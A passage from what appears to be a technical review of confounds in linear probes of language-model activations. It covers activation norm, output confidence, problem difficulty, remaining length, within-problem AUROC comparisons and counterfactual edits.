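Zhang and colleagues also ran an intervention, which gives evidence that doesn't depend on sums. In the last quarter of the layers, they multiplied unusually large activations by 0.1, and as a control did the same to an equal share of randomly chosen tokens. Qwen3-14B's performance on reasoning benchmarks fell much further when they suppressed the large activations. The control matches the number of tokens and the scaling factor but not the kind of token. At late layers, high norms often occur on words such as "if" and "but", and disrupting these words may hurt performance for reasons unrelated to activation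 size. The experiment shows that tokens with large activations matter more than average, but not that the norm measures reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that important tokens need larger activations because the model must separate the right continuation more sharply from the alternatives. Sharper separation should make the output more certain, but they also find that activation norms in the late layers rise with output entropy, a measure of uncertainty, with correlations of 0.52–0.67. They acknowledge that the norm probably reflects a mix of factors, including difficulty and subject.

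### Output confidence and per-token loss

Researchers claim that many probes detect when a model is about to make a mistake. A probe can do this by estimating the model's confidence, which anyone can read from the output probabilities without examining internal activity. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested how much of such a signal remains after controlling for confidence.

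He used the loss on each token of Wikipedia text, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Confidence is the probability of the model's top choice. At a confidence of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 if the top choice is right and at least 2.3 if it is wrong. Carmichael's target is the part of the loss that confidence and activation norm don't predict. Unlike the studies in the previous section, he residualized the target instead of the activations:

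1. On the training tokens, he fitted a linear regression of loss on confidence and norm.
2. He labelled a token 1 if its actual loss was above the prediction and 0 otherwise.
3. He trained a linear probe to predict this label from the activation at one layer.
4. On held-out tokens, he measured the partial Spearman correlation between the probe's score and the loss, controlling for confidence and norm.

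For the last step, he replaced every quantity by its rank. With the ranked covariates and a constant in the columns of C, the part of a variable x that they don't predict is:

r(x) = x − C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀx

The partial correlation is the ordinary correlation between r(score) and r(loss). With a single covariate c, this simplifies to:

(ρ(score, loss) − ρ(score, c) ρ(loss, c)) / √((1 − ρ(score, c)²)(1 − ρ(loss, c)²))

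If score and loss each correlate with confidence at −0.7, confidence alone would produce a correlation of 0.49 between them. The partial correlation controlling for confidence would therefore be zero if the observed correlation were 0.49, and 0.22 if it were 0.60.

The table shows the results for three open-weight models.

| Controlled for | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen2.5-7B | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|
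| Nothing | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Norm | 0.514 | 0.646 | 0.212 |
| Confidence | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Confidence and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Confidence, norm and logit entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Confidence is an important confound here, but size is not, since adding the activation norm to a regression that already includes confidence makes almost no difference. Across 14 models from six families, controlling for both removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation, ranging from 43.8% to 75.8%.

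Entropy also matters because confidence measures only the probability of the top choice. Suppose two predictions both give their top choice a probability of 0.5. In the first, a single alternative has the other 0.5, so the loss if the top choice is wrong is 0.69. In the second, 1,000 alternatives share the other 0.5 equally, so that loss is 7.6. The two predictions have the same confidence, but the second has much higher entropy. A probe that partly tracks entropy will therefore predict loss even with confidence held constant.

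Carmichael describes the removed part as output confidence "in disguise". This is right for building a monitor, since confidence can be read directly from the model's output, but it doesn't show that the removed part was spurious. A middle layer may contain information that a token is hard to predict, and later layers may use that information to lower the model's confidence. Confidence is then an effect of the internal signal, and controlling for it removes the part of the signal that the model used.

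### How independent of the output is the rest?

Confidence and entropy are only two summaries of the output. For a stricter control, Carmichael trained a small network with one hidden layer to predict the loss from the model's final-layer activations, and added its predictions to the covariates. In GPT-2, the partial correlation at layer 8 fell from 0.288 to 0.140. He concludes that the middle layer contains information that the readouts he tested do not recover from the final layer. The result held in Qwen2.5-7B when he made the predictor up to eight times as wide.

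His results suggest that this predictor is too weak to establish independence from the output. In Qwen2.5-7B, controlling for it left a partial correlation of 0.137, while controlling for entropy left 0.103. The model computes its output probabilities from the final-layer activations, so a good predictor with access to those activations should remove at least as much of the correlation as entropy does. The predictor's width evidently did not limit it. Some of what looks independent of the output may be information in the output that the predictor missed.

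Carmichael uses the same covariates to construct the target and to evaluate the probe. The second use may seem circular, but it is necessary because the labels still depend on confidence after the first. Suppose, ignoring norm, that the regression predicts a loss of 5 minus 5 times the confidence (his fitted coefficients on confidence are near −5). At a confidence of 0.9 it predicts 0.5, so a token gets label 1 only if the top choice is wrong, which happens about 10% of the time in a well-calibrated model. At a confidence of 0.2 it predicts 4, and probably far more than 10% of tokens have a higher loss. A probe can therefore learn to predict the labels partly from confidence, and controlling for confidence again during evaluation removes that contribution.

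Carmichael ran several checks to see whether the procedure creates a signal by itself:

- Fitting the regression on separate documents changed the partial correlation by at most 0.017 in four models.
- Training on shuffled labels gave 0.014 on average in GPT-2, compared with 0.292 for the real labels. Untrained random probes also scored near zero in most models.
- The same procedure gave only 0.091 in Llama 3.2 3B, and −0.029 in Qwen2.5-7B when he trained the probe on C4, a collection of web text.
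- Four simple statistics of the activations, including the norm and the sum of squared entries, had partial correlations between −0.110 and −0.002 in GPT-2.

The first two are good evidence against an artefact of fitting. The last is weaker than it looks. The norm and the sum of squares rank tokens identically, and the evaluation removes whatever ranked norm predicts, so both had to score near zero. The failure of probes trained on C4 is also ambiguous. Probes trained on Wikipedia text do work on C4, with a partial correlation of 0.191 in Qwen2.5-7B, so the signal is present there and training on C4 should have found it. Carmichael attributes the failure to noisier labels.

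None of these checks can detect a nuisance variable that is missing from both the target and the evaluation. In a separate analysis, Carmichael attributes about 67% of the raw signal to confidence, entropy, token frequency and how unusual the activation is, taken together. The GPT-2 probe also did much better on Python code (0.539) than on the Wikipedia text used to train it. Carmichael suggests that the probe tracks structural predictability, such as where a bracket must close, which would be a property of the text as much as of the quality of the model's decisions.

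The probe's practical benefit is small compared with chance. Carmichael counted a token as an error if its loss was above the median, and let the probe and a confidence monitor each flag 20% of tokens. In GPT-2, the errors that the probe caught and the confidence monitor missed made up 14.9% of all errors. A monitor that flagged tokens at random would catch 13.0%, which is a fifth of the roughly 65% of errors that the confidence monitor misses. On three question-answering tasks, the probe's share was between 10.9% and 13.4% in seven of nine tests. Carmichael did not compute a random baseline for these tasks and says he does not claim an advantage over chance there.

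His main conclusion is that a model's architecture determines whether the signal survives training. In the Pythia models, which share training data and a similar training procedure, three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored 0.100–0.106, and six runs with other shapes scored 0.208–0.382. No other shape has 24 layers or 16 heads, so, as he notes, the effects of layers and heads can't be separated. He also reports a permutation test on eight of these runs, in which the two with this shape had the largest gap from the rest of all 28 possible pairs (p = 0.036). But the two lowest scores always form the pair with the largest gap, so this p-value is meaningful only if he chose the grouping before seeing the scores. The scores also change during training. Less than halfway through, Pythia-1.4B, one of the three low-scoring runs, scored 0.214, which is within the range of the other six.

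### Difficulty, topic and uncertainty

In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict the difficulty ratings of problems in DeepMath, a mathematics dataset, from the final-layer activation at the end of the prompt. They then calculated the partial correlation between the probe's predictions and the ratings, controlling for prompt length, topic and the entropy of the first output token.

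| Spearman correlation with rated difficulty | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.846 | 0.866 | 0.820 |
| First-token entropy | 0.599 | 0.387 | 0.175 |
| Prompt length | 0.002 | 0.246 | 0.101 |
| Probe, after all controls | 0.100 | 0.427 | 0.291 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the probe captures information about difficulty beyond the model's uncertainty. The correlations stay positive after the controls are applied, but they fall a long way, and entropy can't be the main reason. In the Qwen model, the probe alone accounts for 0.846², or 72%, of the variance in difficulty ranks. After the controls, it explains only 0.100², or 1%, of the variance they leave unexplained. If all the figures come from the same problems, the controls alone must account for at least 71% of the variance. Entropy accounts for 36%, and prompt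 length is almost unrelated to difficulty, so most of the rest is probably due to topic.

Some fields of mathematics are harder than others, so a probe might predict difficulty by identifying a problem's field and using that field's average rating, much as the probe for place names in an earlier section could rely on countries. Lee and colleagues also applied their probes, without retraining, to 500 problems from another dataset, MATH. They measured the correlation with difficulty within each of its seven subjects, and the averages for the three models were 0.492, 0.220 and 0.430, about the same as over all subjects together. Broad subject therefore doesn't explain the result on MATH, though narrower topics, prompt length or entropy still might.

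They also tested whether particular attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module, control the probe's estimate. They strengthened the heads associated with easy problems and weakened those associated with hard ones, and then did the same to other heads with similar activation norms. A second probe, trained on separate data, measured the change in estimated difficulty.

| Heads changed to lower the estimate | Qwen | DeepSeek distilled | Llama |
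|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for difficulty | −0.135 | −0.653 | −0.273 |
| Matched by norm | −0.158 | +0.537 | −0.056 |
| Random | −0.370 | −0.073 | +0.010 |

In the DeepSeek and Llama models, the controls had substantially weaker or opposite effects, as Lee and colleagues say, but in Qwen both controls lowered the difficulty estimate more than the selected heads did. When they tried to raise the estimate instead, norm-matched heads in the DeepSeek model had more than twice the effect of the selected ones (+0.833 against +0.379). Scaling heads of a similar size can therefore change a difficulty estimate considerably, whatever those heads normally do.

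### Separating a concept from a general rise

In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) asked models to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about a concept such as bread. They built a direction for each concept by subtracting the average activation for 99 unrelated words from the activation for the concept. They then measured the projection of the model's activations onto this direction. For Gemma 3 27B, they also reported the projection's two factors, which are the activation's norm and its cosine with the direction.

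When Gemma was told to think about the concept, the projection rose mainly because the cosine rose. When it was told not to, the cosine in the later layers stayed above its baseline (the level without any instruction), but the norm fell, so the projection ended up close to its own baseline. For example, a norm of 100 with a cosine of 0.10 and a norm of 80 with a cosine of 0.125 both give a projection of 10. Someone looking only at projections would conclude that the model had returned to its normal state, even though the activation still pointed more towards the concept than usual. Because of normalization, the cosine is probably closer to what the next layer receives.

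They dealt with processing load in a different way. Gemma had to factor polynomials at five levels of difficulty, on which its accuracy fell from 96% to 11%, while thinking about one of 30 concepts. As difficulty increased, readings for concepts that the instruction hadn't mentioned rose too. Kowalski and colleagues therefore calculated:

corrected reading = rise for the instructed concept − average rise for the other 29

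If "bread" rises by 5 and the other concepts rise by 3 on average, the corrected reading for bread is the difference, 2. If a harder problem adds 2 to every concept, the uncorrected reading for bread rises to 7, but the corrected reading stays at 2. In the real data, the corrected reading fell slightly with difficulty, but the confidence interval for the trend included zero.

Researchers can use this correction without knowing whether the general rise comes from size, load or something else, but it works only if the cause affects all the directions equally. For a probe of deception or fear, the comparison directions would have to be about as sensitive to load as the probe, and directions for bread and milk may not be.

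### When load is part of the target

Whether researchers should remove the effect of load depends on the claim. Kowalski and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can maintain a particular concept, so a rise common to all concepts is a nuisance. Zhang and colleagues want to measure something close to the effort a problem demands, so holding difficulty constant would remove much of it. They still need to rule out response length and vocabulary as explanations.

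Whether topic is a confound in the difficulty study depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model's activations distinguish hard problems from easy ones, it doesn't matter that the model may do this by recognizing the field. A system that gives hard problems more computing time could use a probe of those activations without correcting for topic. If the claim is that the model assesses each individual problem, topic is a confound, and the partial correlations are the relevant evidence. Controlling for entropy is harder to justify under either claim, because registering a problem as hard may be what makes the model uncertain about its first token.

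If a study of reasoning types claims to have found a representation of deduction, processing load is a confound. Including easy and hard problems of every type is better than removing load by regression, because it shows whether the measurement depends on load within a type and whether types differ at the same load.

Researchers could easily overlook one form of load, the amount a model still has to write. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict the number of remaining tokens from the activations of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On natural-language datasets, the probes' errors were between 0.57 and 0.88 times those of a statistical baseline. A probe for any property associated with longer answers, such as difficulty or a coming failure, could therefore rely on expected length. Controlling for token position does not prevent this,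 because two responses can have very different lengths remaining at their tenth token.

Load can also be hard to separate from the state that causes it, as with remaining length. When a model wrote a word such as "Wait", which often introduces a correction, the predicted remaining length rose by more than 70 tokens on average. A probe trained to detect that a model has noticed an error could succeed by tracking only this increase. Adjusting for expected length would remove a real consequence of noticing the error, however, because correcting it takes more text. A more informative test would compare corrections with other events that lengthen a response by a similar amount, such as the start of a second example, and check whether the probe responds only to the corrections.

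## Comparing attempts at the same problem

Difficulty is also the main confound in claims that a model's activations show, early in a chain of thought, whether the answer will be right. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained linear probes on the first tokens of reasoning and reached an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reported 0.79 after the first reasoning step and 0.95 at the end of the solution. They concluded that models detect their own errors even while the text they write sounds confident.

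A model has little room to make a mistake in four tokens, but those tokens come after the whole question, when activations already predict the problem's difficulty. The probe could therefore score well regardless of what happens in the attempt.

In David's data, Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of 750 easy problems and 32.1% of 750 hard ones. Predicting success from this grouping alone would give an AUROC of about 0.77. David's probe also worked within each group, with an AUROC of 0.77 on the easy problems and 0.72 on the hard ones, so it used more than the grouping. But each group combined two of the dataset's difficulty levels, and the model attempted each problem only once, so we can't tell from these data whether the probe detected something about the attempt or just finer differences between problems.

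### Splitting the AUROC

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows why a high AUROC can't settle this. The pairs of successful and failed attempts that it compares come either from one problem or from two. If λ is the share of pairs from one problem, then:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC

A score that depends only on the question is the same for every attempt at a problem, so all pairs of attempts at that problem tie. Each tie counts as half, so the within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5, however well the score ranks the problems.

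Suppose a model makes ten attempts at an easy problem and succeeds nine times, and makes ten at a hard problem and succeeds once. A score that only ranks the easy problem above the hard one gives this result:

| Successful attempt from | Failed attempt from | Pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 9 × 9 = 81 | Right |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong |
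| Easy problem | Easy problem | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie |

The AUROC is (81 + 18/2)/100 = 0.90, even though the score contains no information about any attempt. In the formula, λ is 0.18, the within-problem AUROC is 0.5 and the between-problem AUROC is 81/82 (0.988).

Pairs from the same problem become rarer as the number of problems grows. With 50 easy and 50 hard problems of this kind, λ is 0.0036. Ranking all the same-problem pairs correctly instead of leaving them tied would raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.002. With one attempt per problem, as in David's study, λ is zero.

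A probe may still detect how an attempt is going, which would also help it rank attempts at different problems. Ranking attempts by the model's true success rate on each problem is the best that any score based on the problem alone can do, so a probe that beat this ranking would have to be using information about the attempt.

### Estimating difficulty from the other attempts

Researchers can't observe a true success rate, but they can estimate it from a model's other attempts at the same problem. For attempt j out of k attempts, the leave-one-out pass rate is:

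d(j) = (number of successes among the other k − 1 attempts) / (k − 1)

Bulut computed this for 192,315 public solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, to 91,573 mathematics problems. The estimate predicted success with an AUROC of 0.873, without using the question, the solution or any activation. For 92% of the problems, it used only one other attempt. The AUROC was 0.917 on 64 graduate-level science questions, each answered 256 times by Llama-3.3-70B.

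The score has to leave out each attempt's own outcome, or it would contain the answer it is meant to predict. But this creates a bias in the opposite direction. If nine of ten attempts succeed, each successful attempt scores eight out of nine, while the failed attempt scores nine out of nine. The same happens in every problem with both outcomes, so the proxy's within-problem AUROC is always 0. The right benchmark for "no information about the attempt" is still 0.5. The bias also tends to make the proxy understate what difficulty can explain. In the example with two problems, it turns all 18 ties into errors and lowers the pooled AUROC from 0.90 to 0.81.

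Difficulty alone can produce AUROCs in the published range, as the 0.873 shows, but this doesn't establish that it did so in any particular study. The figure depends on how much the problems differ in difficulty, and the probe studies used different models and problems.

### One probe, evaluated both ways

A more direct test evaluates the same probe across problems and within them. Bulut used a public collection of solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with 256 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems. He ran the saved text through a compressed copy of the model to obtain activations, then trained probes with a method close to David's. He calculated the pooled AUROC from eight attempts at each problem and the within-problem AUROC from all 5,632 attempts at the 22 problems with enough successes and failures.

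| Tokens of reasoning | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

After four tokens, the pooled result is almost the same as David's, but the probe ranks attempts at the same problem no better than chance. The 95% interval for the within-problem figure is 0.466 to 0.527, which rules out all but a very small average effect for this probe. This average weights problems by their number of failures, and weighting them by success–failure pairs instead gives 0.515, with an upper limit of 0.562.

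The pooled AUROC then falls quickly. Bulut suggests that the probe detects information left over from the prompt, which fades as the model writes. But the AUROC of David's probe stayed around 0.8 for about 100 tokens, possibly because David stopped every solution at 512 tokens, while the public collection allowed 32,000. Under the shorter limit, success probably depended partly on whether the solution was short enough to finish, and activations can predict remaining length. Bulut's reconstruction therefore explains David's result at four tokens better than the later ones.

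A probe trained on many problems can become accurate by learning to recognize difficulty, so it might also miss a within-problem signal. After seeing the main result, Bulut tested for this by subtracting each problem's average activation and training new probes on what remained. The new probes had a within-problem AUROC of 0.490 after four tokens and 0.556 after 32 (interval 0.522 to 0.588), and it was between 0.52 and 0.54 after that.

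He also trained a separate probe for each problem. After four tokens, three of the 22 probes had AUROCs of 0.78, 0.84 and 0.92. With shuffled labels, no probe exceeded 0.76, so chance is unlikely to explain all three. These problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures and hardly affect the weighted average. In two of them, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model sometimes answered without reasoning.

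### Adding early signals to a question-only baseline

Where a model has made only one attempt per problem, researchers can instead test whether internal signals improve a prediction based on the question. Bulut ran such a test on two small open-weight models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, and fixed the procedure before looking at the held-out results. The baseline used the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, five simple counts from its text, and which model was answering. Bulut then added 15 summary statistics from the first 512 tokens, such as the average output entropy and how much the activation changed from one token to the next.

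On the 33 held-out attempts, AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.853, a gain of 0.026 (95% interval −0.054 to 0.167). The test therefore found no reliable improvement, but it didn't rule out a moderate one. Bulut had not set an equivalence margin, the size below which an effect would count as negligible, so the result can't establish that the early signals add nothing.

The test was also less sensitive than its 33 attempts might suggest, because the baseline already ranked all 16 of Gemma's attempts perfectly and only Ministral's 17 left room for improvement. The 15 summaries also discard most of the information in an activation, so a probe on the full vector might have done better. The within-problem comparison is therefore stronger evidence against the early-success claim than this test is.

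Adding activations from the prompt, taken before the model starts to answer, could also improve the text-based baseline. In *Scout Before You Route*, Milios and Pal (2026) show that such activations can be useful even when they come from a different model. They passed each question through Qwen3-4B without generating anything, and trained linear probes to predict whether other models would solve it and how many tokens they would write. On eight of nine datasets, using these predictions to choose a model for each question cost 9–33% less than assuming each model's median length, at the same accuracy. The predictions cannot depend on how an attempt goes, because they are made before it starts.

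### Continuing an attempt or starting again

Researchers sometimes look for a breakthrough, a moment in a chain of thought when the model's chance of solving the problem seems to jump. They cut the text at several points, sample continuations from each and check for a rise in the success rate. The token limit on continuations can create such a rise by itself. Suppose a routine solution takes 3,000 tokens and each continuation may use 1,000. Continuations from the 500th token run out of space, while those from the 2,000th succeed, even if no important idea came in between. A probe trained to separate activations before and after this "breakthrough" could succeed by detecting how much of the solution remains.

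Bulut corrects for this by giving new attempts the same total number of tokens. For a prefix of t tokens and a continuation limit of B, he computes:

advantage(t) = success rate when continuing with B tokens − success rate when restarting with t + B tokens

In the example, continuing from the 2,000th token and restarting with 3,000 tokens both succeed, so the advantage is zero. If only a quarter of restarts succeeded, the advantage would be 0.75, and the prefix would contain something that the same amount of new reasoning rarely produces.

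Bulut applied this to 89 MATH problems on the same two small models, for 178 combinations of problem and model. He sampled at least four continuations at each cut, with a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens. A prefix counted only if at least 75% of its continuations succeeded, the success rate stayed that high at the next cut, and the advantage was at least 0.5. Three combinations met these conditions. In two of them, restarts with 4,096 tokens also reached the 75% threshold, which left one.

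This count may understate how common breakthroughs are. In 84 of the 178 combinations, neither continuations nor 4,096-token restarts solved the problem reliably, so there was little chance of finding a breakthrough. The margin of 0.5 is also strict, and lowering it to 0.25 raised the number of qualifying combinations from three to seven. Bulut used only one original solution per combination.

The earlier reasoning still had some value. In 13 of Ministral's combinations, continuations became reliable only at the last cut. Nine of these allowed an exact comparison, and continuing did better than restarting in all nine, with a median advantage of 0.31. But restarts with 8,192 tokens reached the threshold in 11 of the 13, so the prefixes mostly saved tokens and seldom led to a solution that a longer restart could not reach.

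A larger restart limit helped Ministral much more than Gemma. Among problems in the largest group that a model did not solve almost immediately, raising the limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens increased the share Ministral solved from 0% to 79%, while Gemma's share stayed at 10–12%. An uncontrolled search for breakthroughs is therefore much more misleading for Ministral than for Gemma.

### Signals within a problem

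Probes find differences between attempts at the same problem when they use activations from the end of the reasoning. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per question for 1,000 factual questions from each of four datasets. Their linear probe used the activation between the reasoning and the answer. For Qwen3-14B, they compared the probe with answer frequency, the share of the ten samples that gave the same answer.

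| Dataset | Probe, all answers | Probe, within question | Answer frequency, within question |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 |
| NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 |
| SimpleQA | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 |

The within-question AUROCs are clearly above chance but well below the overall ones. Most of the probe's apparent performance therefore comes from separating questions the model can answer from those it can't. This explains why choosing the answer with the highest probe score did about as well as majority voting. However, the probe needs only one sample, while measuring answer frequency takes several.

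Yuan and colleagues also compared attempts at the same problem, but only with the probe for complete solutions. Failed attempts had higher error scores in four models, by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed with equal spread, these differences correspond to AUROCs of about 0.54 to 0.69. The AUROC for Qwen2.5-3B, the source of the 0.95, would be about 0.65. Each model had only 13 to 24 problems with both successful and failed attempts, and a fifth model showed no significant difference. Using the probe to choose one of 12 solutions by Qwen2.5-3B gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for majority voting.

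*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for finished computer programs. It studies diffusion language models, which repeatedly revise a partly hidden text instead of writing it from left to right. In DiffuCoder-7B, a probe separated working from failing programs for the same task with an AUROC of 0.842, and the average entropy of the model's output did almost as well, at 0.838. These figures come from only 19 tasks, and the researchers chose the probe's layer using the same data.

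Early signals that distinguish attempts at the same problem are harder to find, but *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports one. Kirin studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token, and used a probe to predict success on logic questions from activations over the first 48 tokens of each solution. Solutions that had already stated an answer by then were excluded. Across questions, the probe predicted success about as well as token probabilities and question features combined (AUROC 0.683 against 0.681). But in 73 pairs of one right and one wrong solution to the same question, it scored the right one higher 74% of the time (interval 64–83%).

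The difference between right and wrong attempts seems to be timing. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the answer usually appeared sooner in the wrong attempt. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the pairs where it did not. On the 73 pairs, a classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe, at 75%. Comparing attempts at the same problem removes everything they share, including difficulty, but attempts also differ in length, wording and how quickly they reach an answer, and these differences can also be confounds. Kirin's results on school mathematics and on a related model were too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

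Sampling continuations can also show what kind of failure a probe detects. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) sampled continuations from different points in wrong solutions by Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. In some solutions, almost no continuation succeeded from any point, even the start; in others, success became unlikely only after a particular step, or remained possible throughout. Their probe for final correctness had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77–0.78 for features of the written text.

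For the 8B model, this probe wrongly gave at least a 50% chance of being correct to 81% of the solutions that failed at a particular step and to about the same share of those that were hopeless from the start. It made this mistake on only 47% of the failed solutions where success remained possible. A probe that detected only difficulty should have done best on the hopeless problems, so by the end of a solution this probe was using something else, though not necessarily the error itself. A differently trained probe on the same activations reversed the original probe's ordering, giving lower scores to solutions that failed at a particular step than to those where success remained possible.

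The strongest published results for probes during reasoning come from intermediate answers, which a model states before it continues checking or tries another approach. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether these answers were correct. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.9 on AIME problems with a 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers did not compare the probes with a question-only baseline or test whether they could distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same problem. Bulut predicts that these controls would substantially reduce the reported figures.

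One of their results suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's accuracy rose from about 65% a tenth of the way towards an intermediate answer to 79% at the answer itself. The problem's difficulty doesn't change between those points, so the rise probably reflects information about the particular answer, unless difficulty becomes easier to decode. Chains of thought that contain both right and wrong intermediate answers would allow a more direct test, because the problem and the attempt would be the same for both. This test would need a control for position, such as the within-position shuffle that Mehrafarin and Konstas used, because wrong answers probably tend to come earlier in a chain than right ones.

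## Inputs edited to change only the nuisance

When researchers compare attempts at the same problem, they depend on what the model happened to write, but they have much more control over its input. They can edit one property of a text without changing the target, then check whether the probe's score changes. If it does, the score depends on something other than the target.

### Matched pairs, counterfactual edits and placebos

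A matched pair is two texts that differ in a single respect. The Tylenol messages differed only in the dose, and changing the dose changed the property that the researchers wanted to read. A test for a confound instead changes the nuisance and keeps that property constant. Suppose a probe is meant to measure a diner's opinion of the service, and a review praises both the waiter and the soup. A counterfactual edit turns the sentence about the soup into a complaint and leaves the sentence about the waiter unchanged. Both versions express the same opinion of the service, so the probe should give them the same score.

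Any rewording changes the activations slightly, so the two scores will rarely be identical. Researchers estimate how much change to expect by using placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms and alter neither the target nor the nuisance. If nuisance edits change the score clearly more than placebo edits of about the same size, the probe depends on the nuisance.

Unlike regression, editing works even if the target and the nuisance always occur together in the original data, because it creates the missing combinations. In the study of reasoning types, for example, Sahoo and colleagues could have rewritten some of the deductive questions in another dataset's layout. The hard part is editing the nuisance without changing anything else.

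### How Klein measured sensitivity

Klein used edited texts in four main settings to test whether equally accurate probes are also equally sensitive to a nuisance. The last column gives the share of edits that passed the checks described below.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Edits | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 210 | 41% |
| Short biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,561 | 93% |
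| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Contains a negation | 1,427 | 58% |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Writer refers to themselves | 1,083 | 68% |

Crowd workers had written the restaurant edits for an existing dataset, and a language model made the rest. In the biographies, it swapped pronouns, first names and gendered nouns. In the Amazon reviews, it added or removed a negation or a first-person word, for example by changing "doesn't work" to "fails".

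Klein sampled the training texts so that target and nuisance agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of them. At 50% the two are uncorrelated, and at 90% their correlation is 0.8. For each agreement rate, Klein trained 70 standard probes on Qwen2.5-7B and 70 on Gemma-2-9B. The probes differed in layer, fitting method and settings, and none used the nuisance labels.

The main measure, CF_N, compares the effect of the edit with the effect of the target:

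CF_N = (average change in score when an edit flips the nuisance) / (average score when T = 1 − average score when T = 0)

CF_N is positive if the score moves towards the nuisance value that usually went with T = 1 in training. A value of 0 means no net shift, and 1 means flipping the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target does. The score T + 0.5N from the first section has a CF_N of 0.5, although its AUROC is perfect. Shifts in opposite directions can cancel, so Klein also reports the average absolute change.

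A second measure, CONFLICT, requires nuisance labels but no edits. It is the probe's AUROC for the target on only those texts where target and nuisance disagree, such as reviews that praise the service and criticize the food. A probe that relies more on the food than on the service will rank these texts in the wrong order and score below 0.5. A high value doesn't validate a probe, because the score −N, which depends only on the nuisance, also ranks all these texts correctly.

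### Whether an edit changed anything else

Two language models judged each pair of texts, shown in random order, without being told which version had been edited or what was supposed to have changed. Klein kept a pair only if both models judged that the target was the same, the nuisance had changed, and the edit had caused no other major change in meaning and no loss of fluency. For the Amazon reviews, Klein used a word list to check the nuisance instead, and the models also had to judge the opinion equally strong in both versions.

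According to human labels for the restaurant reviews, 94% of accepted pairs were correct, compared with 83% of all pairs judged. The judges rejected half of the correct edits, so the accepted pairs may not be typical. In the other settings, Klein planted errors in edits that had already passed. At most 10% of texts with a reversed opinion, a changed occupation or garbled wording got past both judges. Minor factual changes, which the rules partly allowed, passed 52–88% of the time.

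Negation was hard to edit without changing anything else. Two other language models checked a sample of the accepted negation edits and rated 12% and 22% of them as wrong, for example because the opinion had become weaker or stronger. Changing "not good" to "bad" removes the negation but also makes the opinion more negative, so the output of a probe for negative opinion should change.

Some nuisances are hard to change without changing something else. In an additional setting, which Klein reports separately, the target was whether an online comment is toxic, and the nuisance was which group it mentions, Muslims or LGBTQ people. Replacing the group in a sentence about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple changes what the sentence claims. Both judges accepted only 13% of the swaps in one direction and 29% in the other.

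### Equal accuracy, unequal sensitivity

The table shows the results when target and nuisance agreed in 90% of the training texts. The ranges cover only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

| Target and nuisance | Best AUROC, Qwen | CF_N, Qwen | Best AUROC, Gemma | CF_N, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.966 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.979 | 0.25–0.63 |
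| Occupation, gender | 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.998 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Opinion, negation | 0.992 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.994 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Opinion, first person | 0.993 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.994 | 0.06–0.25 |

Among the Qwen probes for restaurant service, changing only the opinion of the food moved the score by 54–83% of the distance between good and bad service. Placebo edits had a median effect of 0.01–0.06 across the settings. For gender and first-person words, the scores of the most sensitive probes moved at least twice as much as those of the least sensitive ones, though their accuracy was nearly the same.

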